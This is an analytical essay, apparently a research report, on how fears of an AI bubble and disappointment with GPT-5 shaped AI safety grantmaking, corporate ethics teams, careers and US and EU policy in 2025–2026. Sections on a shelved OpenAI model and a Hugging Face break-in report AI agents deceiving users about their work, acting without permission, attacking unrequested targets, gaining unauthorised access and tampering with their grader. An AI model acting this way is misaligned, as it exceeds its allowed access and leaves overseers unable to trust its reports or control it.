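A shortage of grantmakers, rather than share prices, sometimes limits giving. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were seriously evaluating AI safety grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reported that one of Hazell's colleagues expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year. It also warned that if the organisation hired one person fewer, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

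The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Fund brings in temporary evaluators who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that either this works, and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or the Fund is doing harm.

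The Coefficient Giving employee replied that some of these organisations want money from other sources, some had only recently received grants, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet the funder's standard. The staff also spent much of their time designing new organisations and finding people to run them. This reply answers part of Alexander's objection, but it also means that the shortage depends partly on the standard a funder sets, and that a funder could spend faster by accepting weaker projects or checking them less.

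Funders have since sped up. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and a $10 million grant for a new institute took 12 days from the first conversation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, above its estimate of $14–28 million, but the head of the organisation that runs the fund admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays.

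Because grantmakers are scarce, some donors may have more money than their staff can give away, and a moderate fall in share prices need not reduce those donors' grants. But the money they have not yet granted remains invested, and any of it in AI shares could lose value before a grantmaker has time to approve a project.

### Whether fear of a crash has changed anyone's giving

No large funder appears to have said publicly that fear of a crash made it give sooner, later or less. Besides shorter timelines, Coefficient Giving's main stated reason for moving quickly is that it expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to grow now so that they can use it well. A crash that destroyed the new fortunes would remove this reason and leave the organisations Coefficient Giving had helped grow competing for less money.

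*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* comes closest to advice based on fear of a crash. It urged people with shares in AI companies to sell most of the shares they planned to donate, partly to diversify away from those companies. But its first reason was again that safety money would soon be plentiful, so a dollar donated before then would do more good. It recommended selling even to people who expected the shares to rise much faster than the market.

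One reader replied that donors would know more in a year. In the reader's made-up example, $1 given to a good project today does as much good as $1.70 given to the same project next year. Because the donor might find a better project by then, $1.40 of uncommitted money next year would be as good as $1 given today. The donor should therefore wait only if the shares are likely to gain more than 40%. On this reasoning, expecting a crash is a reason to give at once. But Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, so someone who sold in February for fear of a crash would have missed a gain much larger than 40%.

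In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), the donor Jeff Kaufman reached a similar conclusion about giving early, but he treated the risk of a crash as a reason against it. He thought he should probably donate more that year because money from Anthropic's staff would make later gifts less valuable. He noted, however, that Anthropic could fail. The field would then be short of money in later years, and a donor who had kept some back could do more good with it.

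The effect of expecting a crash depends on what the donor owns. A donor who holds AI shares should sell or give before the fall, while one whose money is safe has a reason to save some for the years afterwards, when other donors have less. Todd thought a crash quite possible but expected it to have little effect on his view of how much the world should spend on AI safety. He mainly advised organisations to have a plan for one. Private donors may have let the prospect of a crash affect their giving without saying so, and people who decided not to give would not appear in any list of funders.

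## Nervous investors, company safety teams and careers

Donors can draw on savings when markets fall, but a company's safety staff depend on a budget that executives can cut within weeks. Many companies cut such staff in the technology downturn of 2022–23. Technology companies shed nearly 160,000 jobs in 2022 and announced more than 101,000 further cuts early in 2023, PYMNTS reported. The safety staff who were laid off mostly worked on biased algorithms, hate speech and misinformation, not on loss of control over AI. Like many AI safety researchers, though, they earned no revenue and sometimes had to ask colleagues to slow down.

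### The cuts of 2022–23

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 people in 2020, seven after a reorganisation in October 2022 and none by March 2023, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The final cut was part of 10,000 redundancies, but John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, had explained the October reorganisation by telling the team that the pressure from Microsoft's leaders to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". Most of those who left the team in October moved to other jobs at Microsoft, and the company said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing.

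At Twitter the reasons were harder to separate. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees, saying it was losing more than $4 million a day (Fortune, 2022). The ethical AI team was among the first he cut. Its former head, Rumman Chowdhury, blamed "ideology and misunderstanding" about what ethics teams do (Berkman Klein Center, 2023). According to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023), the team knew Musk intended to eliminate it and hurried to publish months of research before the takeover. Musk's opinions therefore explain this cut at least as well as the downturn does.

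Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022, though Fortune (2022) reported that most would get other roles in the company. Google cut Jigsaw, a unit that builds tools for moderating online content, by at least a third, but denied that it was cutting back on responsible AI.

The next table compares these cuts with the change in each company's total workforce. The Twitter team figures come from *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), a report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which legally required the company to disclose its staffing. Musk gave the company-wide figure for Twitter in April 2023.

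| Company | Staff affected | Change in those staff | Change across the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ethics and society team | about 30 to 0 | about −5% |
| Meta | Responsible Innovation team | about 24 to 0, most reassigned | −13% |
| Google | Jigsaw | at least −33% | about −6% |
| Twitter | Trust and safety engineers | 279 to 55 (−80%) | about −80% |
| Twitter | All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 to 2,849 (−30%) | about −80% |

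Small specialist teams shrank much more than the companies around them. Twitter's trust and safety operation as a whole shrank much less, mainly because the company kept most of its contractors. It lost 52% of the content moderators it employed directly but only 12% of those on contract. In the first round of layoffs, trust and safety lost about 15% of its staff while the company lost half, according to Engadget's *Twitter’s Head of Safety says election integrity is ‘top priority’*. A social network needs people to remove illegal posts every day, but it can run for years without anyone studying whether its algorithms are fair.

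The remaining staff took longer to respond to reports of hateful conduct. The median response time rose from 10 hours to 12 for public posts and from 16 to 28 for private messages. But the company's Australian figures also show about a fifth more reports per day after the takeover, so the loss of staff may not explain all of the increase.

These cases probably exaggerate how badly safety staff fared, because journalists notice when a team with "ethics" in its name disappears, and nobody compiled a list of the teams that survived. Other research without an immediate product was vulnerable too. VentureBeat reported that Meta's 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 included an entire 50-person group working on machine-learning infrastructure. Companies may have cut whatever seemed furthest from revenue, which often included safety work.

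### Why these teams were easy to cut

Interviews from the same period help explain the pattern. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Few had any authority over products. They depended on support from senior leaders and personal relationships with product teams, and they found it hard to persuade anyone to act on harms that had not yet happened. They had more success arguing that regulators would soon require a change or that it would improve the product. Concerns that fitted neither argument tended not to be acted on.

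If that is right, much depends on the kind of downturn. A slump in political attention would weaken the regulatory argument for safety work even if the company had plenty of money. A market correction would leave that argument intact, and disappointed customers might strengthen the argument based on product quality. Research on losing control of future systems would get little support from either argument unless regulators demanded it or current products began to show the same faults.

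The cuts of 2022–23 did not end this kind of work. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in industry, published up to August 2025. They found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and that the work had become more professional and routine, though training was limited and employer support uneven. They also suggest that policymakers can use the prospect of regulation to get companies to build capacity before any rule applies. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft. Most of the studies relied on interviews, so the review is better evidence of what practitioners say they do than of how many people companies employ to do it.

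### Investors in the autumn of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, investors were nervous again, this time about AI itself. The Bank of England had been warning about AI for months. Around the start of September, its governor, Andrew Bailey, cautioned that concentrated and intertwined investments could lead to a correction, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. At the end of that month, *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* (Oral, 2026) reported the Bank's estimate that the debt used to finance AI investment worldwide had doubled in a year to $450 billion.

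The Bank gave its fullest warning on 26 November. It expected the bonds that hyperscalers issue for AI to make up around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings in 2026. Morningstar reports that the industry, including chip makers and data-centre operators, was borrowing more than the governments of some large economies, such as the UK. The hyperscalers' total exposure had passed $4 trillion. This figure combines existing debt with commitments such as leases, guarantees and equipment orders, and Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, distinguishes it from a loss.

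Those promises could affect safety staff in a crash. A company cannot easily cancel a long lease on a data centre, so if it ran short of cash it would have to cut spending that is easier to cancel, such as salaries.

Part of the Bank's concern was circular financing, in which large AI companies invest in smaller ones that use the money to buy the large companies' services. If demand weakens, losses can spread quickly among these companies. Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) argued in October that such doubts, once confined to newspapers and podcasts, had begun to influence where major investors put their money. Less than a week later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost well over half a trillion dollars in market value, its largest fall ever (Tangermann, *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation*, 2026). Shares in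 CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had been declining for months.

### What safety warnings did to share prices

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. One investor could sell in response, because the warning might lead to regulation or fewer new products. Another could buy, reasoning that only a very capable technology would need slowing down. A third could ignore the warning as something AI executives often say.

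The timing is evidence against the first of these readings. The Nasdaq Composite reached its record close on 6 October, after the warnings and about a week after OpenAI shelved a model over safety concerns. The large falls came later and had other apparent causes. Alphabet's shares dropped in the week of its quarterly results. The Nasdaq lost about 4% in the days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a personal scandal, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026).

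Anthropic's listing is further evidence that safety concerns did not frighten investors away. ABC News reported growing public concern about catastrophic risks, partly because of security incidents Anthropic had disclosed and the resignation of one of its researchers. Anthropic was then seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and it listed the next day at $1.5 trillion.

It is harder to tell whether investors saw the warnings as a sign of power or as noise. A proper test would compare AI shares with the rest of the market in the hours after each warning. But in September neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, so investors could react only by trading shares in suppliers and partners with many other sources of income. Noise seems more likely, because if investors had believed the warnings revealed unexpected power, there should have been some visible rush to buy.

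But fear of tougher regulatory scrutiny apparently set off the Nasdaq's sharp one-day fall after the US elections. So investors may ignore a warning about AI until they think a government will act on it. That gives companies a financial reason to resist regulation even when their own leaders have asked for it.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

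The fullest account is Zeff's (2026) Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, which draws on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than its immediate predecessor, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It was also more likely than that model to continue a task without asking permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe.

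This is a fairly weak counterexample to the idea that companies drop safety as soon as investors worry. OpenAI gave up a finished product when critics were already questioning whether AI could pay for itself, but share prices were still close to their peak, so the company was not yet under pressure from a falling market. Also, its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so another incident caused by a model that had failed the company's own tests would have been hard to defend.

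Both faults would also have annoyed customers. A business that hands a task to an agent needs to know what it did and whether it stayed within its instructions. In Ahlawat and colleagues' terms, this was safety as product quality, the kind of concern that was already most likely to succeed inside a company. A model that was reliable for customers but dangerous to everyone else would be a harder test.

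The decision did not slow research on more capable systems. OpenAI planned to focus on making its future models safer and expected them to be even more capable. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Caution therefore led to a delay of weeks, which a company with cash reserves can bear more easily than one that needs the revenue to make its next payment.

### Whether booms do more damage

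Some evidence from 2022–23 suggests that companies broke up their responsible AI teams because of competition rather than a shortage of money. Microsoft broke up its ethics team while it was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI and trying to take market share from Google. Meta split up what remained of its responsible AI team in November 2023, during the AI boom. It moved some members to the group building generative AI products, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. On this view, a boom threatens safety work more than a downturn does, because every company worries about being second.

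Anthropic's pause commitments are the clearest case from a time when money was plentiful. In 2023 the company adopted a policy under which it would stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do, whether or not competitors also stopped. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

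Expecting a downturn cannot easily explain this decision, which came early in a year when Anthropic's valuation soared. The stated reason was competition, which the boom had intensified. The September call for a slower pace fits that reason, because a slowdown that all the leading companies accepted would not let a rival take the lead. Critics can reply that a company can nearly always name a less careful competitor, so a promise that lapses whenever one exists restrains very little.

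The case is limited evidence that booms harm safety. Anthropic had never had to stop training under the policy, and nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise if that had meant losing its place among the leaders. Dropping a commitment is also different from cutting a budget, because a growing company can hire more safety researchers while leaving itself freer to ignore them. Its staff numbers and its promises can therefore give opposite impressions of how much it cares about safety.

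A trough would not necessarily undo the damage. If investors stopped funding larger models everywhere, each company would have less reason to fear that a rival was about to overtake it, and would lose less by pausing. But a company close to running out of money would have more reason to release whatever it could sell. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to ABC News. A company with losses like these depends on investors continuing to fund it, and the danger is greatest if they stop while companies are still racing. Microsoft's team faced something close to this in early 2023, when the company was cutting jobs while racing its rivals.

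### Students and researchers

People choosing a career respond more slowly than executives, but their decisions last longer. After the dot-com crash, many American students turned away from computing. In the autumn of 2000, a few months after the Nasdaq peaked in March, roughly 16,000 students took up computer science as their major at American departments that grant doctorates, according to surveys by the Computing Research Association. By the autumn of 2006, fewer than 8,000 did. Because a degree takes about four years, the number of graduates kept rising until 2004, then fell by more than a third over the next five years.

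Internet use grew throughout those years, so the students were probably reacting to news about jobs, including fears that companies would move programming work abroad. An AI market correction could likewise reduce the supply of technical recruits for AI safety even if capabilities kept improving, and the shortage would be worst several years later. Warnings before the crash seem to have had little effect on students, since enrolment rose in the late 1990s even though many commentators were calling internet shares a bubble.

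Even a steep rise in applications to AI safety training programmes in 2025 and 2026 would be weak evidence that talk of a bubble does not discourage people. Frightening incidents gave people a reason to apply whatever they thought of share prices, and a graduate who cannot find a programming job may apply for any paid research post. Some people also apply to several programmes, so adding up the totals counts them more than once. It would be more useful to ask applicants what they expect to happen to AI, and then check which of them are still in the field two years later.

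Some people in AI safety hope that a crash would help with recruitment, because AI companies would lay off talented researchers or pay them less. Many of these researchers now earn far more than a charity can offer. If their shares lost most of their value, the researchers would give up less by leaving.

The last downturn offers only modest support for this hope. A survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, cited by Fortune (2023), found that 79% of laid-off technology workers had a new job within three months. A safety organisation that took half a year to raise money and advertise a post would have missed most of them. But the figure covers technology workers of all kinds, many of whom could move to banks or retailers that needed programmers. AI researchers might stay available for longer in an AI crash, since the companies that normally compete for them would be cutting staff too.

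A larger obstacle is that safety organisations would need money to hire just when their donors had lost some of theirs and might be raising their standards for grants, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX collapsed. A funder that wanted to recruit from failing AI companies would have to sell some of its AI shares beforehand and save the money for hiring. It would also have to judge quickly which applicants cared about safety and which mainly needed a job, when experienced grantmakers were already scarce.

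## How policymakers reacted to disappointment in 2025 and alarm in 2026

A downturn would affect officials mainly through what they and their voters believe about AI. Those beliefs appeared to change quickly in the United States twice recently. In August 2025 OpenAI released a model that disappointed many people, and White House advisers took it as evidence that fears of runaway AI had been wrong. In September 2026 a researcher's resignation alarmed members of both parties in Congress. Talk of an AI bubble was common both times.

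### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to an expert with a PhD in every subject. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reproduces part of an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely, calls the model "something of a letdown". GPT-5 set records on some benchmarks, but it had technical bugs, and many people felt it was a step backward in everyday use. OpenAI also angered users by withdrawing all its older models without warning, a decision it soon reversed.

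Progress had not slowed, according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, published a week later. GPT-5 was not much larger than earlier models, so there was little reason to expect a leap. It was also on trend by a measure many specialists watch, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks a model can complete. OpenAI had given an important name to a modest refinement. Transformer predicted that policymakers would nevertheless conclude that AI was slowing down and see less urgency in preparing for much more powerful systems.

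Altman had told Congress in 2023 that releasing models gradually would give people and institutions time to adjust. That works only if each release fairly reflects how fast the technology is improving. Officials who judge progress by a famous product can be misled by its name or its bugs, and may then expect capabilities to plateau when no measurement supports that.

### What Sacks and Krishnan concluded

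Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", using a mocking name for people who think AI could destroy humanity. He was rejecting the forecast that the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors far behind and soon become superintelligent. He argued that the best models had similar abilities, that their makers kept overtaking one another, and that each model was developing its own strengths. He also argued that people still had to give the models goals and check their work. He called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* has the fullest text of his post.

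Sacks praised "strong improvement" in quality and price, and conceded that the situation could change. His main point was that power over AI was spread among several companies, which he thought made a dictatorial outcome less likely. That spread is evidence against one company pulling far ahead, but not against losing control of AI, since several companies could each build a system they cannot control. It is also weak evidence about what happens later, because competitors can stay close together until AI starts to do most of the research.

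Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as quoted by Lovely. He had a reasonable case if "imminent" meant within a year. But one disappointing product could not rule out AGI within five or ten years, which is the timescale most safety policy deals with.

Both men had been technology investors and had reasons to oppose regulation regardless of what GPT-5 could do. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* that Sacks's investment firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House. Their remarks show that officials used the disappointment as an argument, but not whether it changed any decision.

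### Four decisions after the launch

Several important decisions followed in the next few months, but all of them had begun before GPT-5 came out.

| Decision | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips for China | In July 2025 the US agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | In August Trump agreed to take 15% of the revenue; in December he allowed sales of the stronger H200 |
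| State AI laws | In July the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules | In December Trump signed an executive order against state laws |
| California's SB 53 | Legislators had been debating the bill since early 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | In July the European Commission refused companies' request for a pause | In November the Commission proposed a delay, which took effect in July 2026 |

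Officials who defended chip sales to China mostly talked about trade. In July the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and he linked the sales to a deal on rare-earth minerals. When Trump allowed the H200 sales in December, he cited American jobs and revenue for taxpayers. Transformer reported that White House technology staff had not vetted the August revenue deal. If so, their opinions about AGI are very unlikely to have determined its terms.

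A belief in slow progress could still have made the sales easier to accept. Someone who expects AGI within a few years may think a shipment of advanced chips gives a rival the means to build it first, while the shipment is closer to an ordinary export for someone who expects a long contest for customers. But no official seems to have justified the sales by saying that AI had disappointed. Members of both parties objected to the deal, and one Democrat called it a dangerous misuse of export controls.

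The campaign against state laws depended even more openly on competition with China. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the December order as an attempt to impose by decree what Congress had refused to pass. An order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. According to the order, American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if the US was to dominate AI. In January 2026 Sacks warned at the World Economic Forum that the country could "lose the AI race" if states passed 1,200 different laws (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). Someone who expected AI to fizzle out would have little reason to make that argument. Sacks doubted AGI but thought AI extremely valuable, and both beliefs led him to oppose strict rules.

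By contrast, Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September, less than eight weeks after the launch that had supposedly discredited the bill's supporters. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Companies had lobbied against tougher state rules that summer. OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat it as complying with state law because it had signed agreements such as the EU's code of practice, and a trade association urged him to oppose the bill. Newsom presented SB 53 as protecting the public while letting the industry grow. He had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, when AI seemed to be advancing rapidly, so the contents of a bill apparently mattered more to him than the public mood about AI.

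In Europe, the official reasons for delaying the duties on high-risk uses of AI were the cost of compliance and missing technical standards, without which companies could not easily prepare to comply. The Commission was also trying to make European industry more competitive. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said in May 2025 that AI might approach human reasoning the following year, so the Commission was not publicly relying on slow progress. The delay also had limited bearing on the risk of losing control of AI, because the high-risk duties mainly concern uses such as recruitment, credit and medical devices. Separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission did not propose to postpone them.

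Three of the four decisions weakened or delayed rules, but the officials gave reasons that would have applied even if GPT-5 had been a great success. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, since a politician may prefer talking about jobs to making a forecast about AGI. The stronger evidence is that each policy began before the disappointment. The disappointment may have helped advocates of deregulation win arguments, but they already had the same aims.

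### Researchers who had more time

Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety for a December 2025 article in MIT Technology Review. Most of them had lengthened their timelines slightly over the previous year. One, the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, said, "Thank God we have more time." Few saw the talk of a bubble as more than a temporary obstacle, and they generally still wanted stronger regulation.

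Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for safety work "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that experts had once placed AGI many decades away and now mostly expected it within 20 years. A delay of a year or two was small compared with that shift. She thought that having many people work on the problem would be justified even if AGI were 30 years away. This is consistent with the models of rational funding, in which a plateau usually affects when safety work is done more than how much is done in total.

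The interviewees worried more about how officials would interpret the delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, thought policy was getting worse and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". Others feared for SB 53, the EU's AI Act and the interest some members of Congress had begun to take in AGI. SB 53 had already become law, but the December order soon gave them reason to fear for its survival.

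Obsolete is good evidence that prominent advocates did not abandon their cause after a disappointing year. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because Lovely chose people already committed to AI safety. That selection would have left out a legislative aide who had been mildly interested in AGI and moved on to another subject after GPT-5. If advocates keep their own views but lose the interest of such aides, their arguments may reach fewer people.

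### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only about four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent systems, and wrote that some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this within ten years at over 10%.

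Members of Congress responded to the warnings within a day or so. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, renewed his push for an AI "kill switch" with support from both parties. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, planned a briefing for senators and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had proposed such a ban and a moratorium on data centres before the warnings, which brought his views a larger audience.

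The response of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, is more informative. In 2025 he led the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI, and that August he was reportedly drafting a law to let AI companies apply for exemptions from existing rules. He now called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Another Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, asked the Speaker of the House to hold a special session on AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). Politicians can easily express alarm, and those who want guardrails may still want weak ones. But the concern had reached people with a record of opposing regulation.

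Four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei thought a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

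His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with governments' help where the law made such agreements difficult.
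- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He thought the models of 2026 had made extra time more valuable. He saw slower progress as something to arrange deliberately so that safety research could catch up, whereas the usual expectation is that people take safety less seriously when progress slows.

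### Trump's answer

By the end of that weekend, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei, but Trump had not. He said the government could add guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He told reporters that the US led China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports a milder view from Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. Johnson wanted some safety measures and a meeting with industry leaders, but he worried about losing to China and saw no need for "everybody to panic right now". The following day, CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quoted Trump as saying that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

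Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, wrote in 2026 that if the companies feared superintelligence, the easiest solution was for them to agree not to build it. He had argued in 2025 that competition between companies made runaway AI less likely, but now he was leaving it to those same competitors to restrain themselves, though each had a commercial reason not to stop first. He still opposed new rules even though his evidence from GPT-5 had become much weaker over the year, which suggests that the disappointment of 2025 had supported his position but was not the basis for it.

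Foreign governments gave Amodei little more encouragement. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media described the proposal as an American strategy to contain China, and that European governments ruled out halting AI. The United States and China could each treat the same call for caution as a trick to help the other.

Doubts about the companies' finances also affected how some people interpreted the warnings. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so quickly. They object to the panic rather than to regulation, and recommend using existing laws. Such suspicion is one way fear of a bubble could weaken support for new safety rules, because a legislator who thinks a company wants a slowdown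 to reduce its spending may not trust its account of the danger. But the same suspicion can also support closer scrutiny of the company.

Policymakers' attention to AI grew faster than legislation. Democratic leaders wanted immediate action but, like Johnson, had not said what Congress should do. In November, Amodei was still proposing principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Two or three months is little time to pass a major law. Still, SB 53 had passed amid the disappointment of autumn 2025, while the alarm a year later had so far produced mainly proposals in Congress. Laws often reflect the concerns of an earlier year because they take so long to write.

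### Did the break-in cause the alarm?

Perhaps incidents drive political attention, and beliefs about a bubble hardly matter. The incident most likely to have done so is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. About a week later, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Axios describes Washington as already "rattled" by the Hugging Face incident when Coxon resigned, and Amodei gives the incident as one of two reasons for proposing a slowdown. The first step he proposes, placing evaluators inside companies, would make such incidents harder to miss or conceal.

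The break-in also weakened part of Sacks's argument from the year before, when he had found it reassuring that models could not set their own goals. At Hugging Face, agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some also tried to tamper with the system that graded their work. People who warned about losing control of AI could now cite an actual incident as well as forecasts.

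The timing fits less well, because the strongest reaction in Congress came in September, some weeks after the companies disclosed the incidents, and Coxon's posts did not report a new one. The summer recess may explain part of the delay. Another part may be that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in late August that gave more detail about the agents' behaviour. But Amodei and others had been warning about extinction for years without this effect. The incidents seem to have made such a warning believable, and an insider's resignation then gave politicians an occasion to respond.

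Some of the attention also came before agents broke into Hugging Face. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Whatever the reasons for it, this was more forceful than anything Trump proposed in September. Also in June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for a technology that in four years had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies. Rapid progress was enough to worry some people even before the break-in.

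A smaller example from August 2025 supports the incident explanation better. In the same week that commentators declared AI had hit its limits, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, and senators from both parties criticised the company. Meta drew this scrutiny despite the disappointment with GPT-5, because the harm did not depend on AI becoming more capable. But the senators focused on child safety, and their attention did nothing obvious for research on controlling advanced AI.

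The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, whereas cryptocurrency regulation had mostly followed failures that cost identifiable people their savings. The incident mattered politically because of what it suggested about more capable systems, so someone convinced that AI was about to plateau could have dismissed it as a software fault. The incident and the rapid progress in AI probably reinforced each other, and their separate effects are hard to estimate. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judges that even the two together were not enough to make Congress likely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident.

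### How much two episodes can establish

People talked about a bubble in both 2025 and 2026, yet concern about AI risk grew in Congress in 2026. Fear of a market correction therefore does not always prevent politicians from paying attention to safety, although their attention might have risen further if investors had been more confident.

Beliefs about capability differed more. In August 2025 many people thought progress was slowing, and in September 2026 the heads of leading companies thought it was accelerating. This comparison is only weak evidence that expecting a capability plateau harms safety policy more than expecting share prices to fall, because too much else changed between the two dates. By September 2026 there had been a serious incident, an insider had resigned, and midterm elections were two months away. Voters were already angry about data centres and electricity bills, and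 Barack Obama was urging Democrats to campaign on AI. Any of these could have made members of Congress more willing to talk about AI's dangers.

The two episodes are not independent either. Trump was president and Sacks advised him during both, and each time the administration's main argument against strict rules was competition with China. A president with other priorities might have reacted differently to the same disappointment or the same warnings. The European delay adds useful evidence because it had a different cause, but it concerned different rules and began under its own political pressures.

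The fall in AI share prices since October 2026 may be a better test, because it began so soon after the companies' warnings. If members of Congress who called for guardrails in September lose interest in 2027 without any sign of a plateau, that would suggest a market correction matters more than it now appears to. Cruz's response would be especially informative, because he has both opposed state rules and called for guardrails within little more than a year.

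## What surveys and experiments show about belief in hype and support for safety

Policymakers' reactions in 2025 and 2026 are hard to interpret because incidents, elections and rapid progress all affected them at once. Surveys and experiments avoid some of this confusion. A survey can show whether people who think AI is overhyped also tend to dismiss its dangers. Researchers need experiments to learn whether one belief causes the other. In these, they randomly assign people different things to read and compare their answers.

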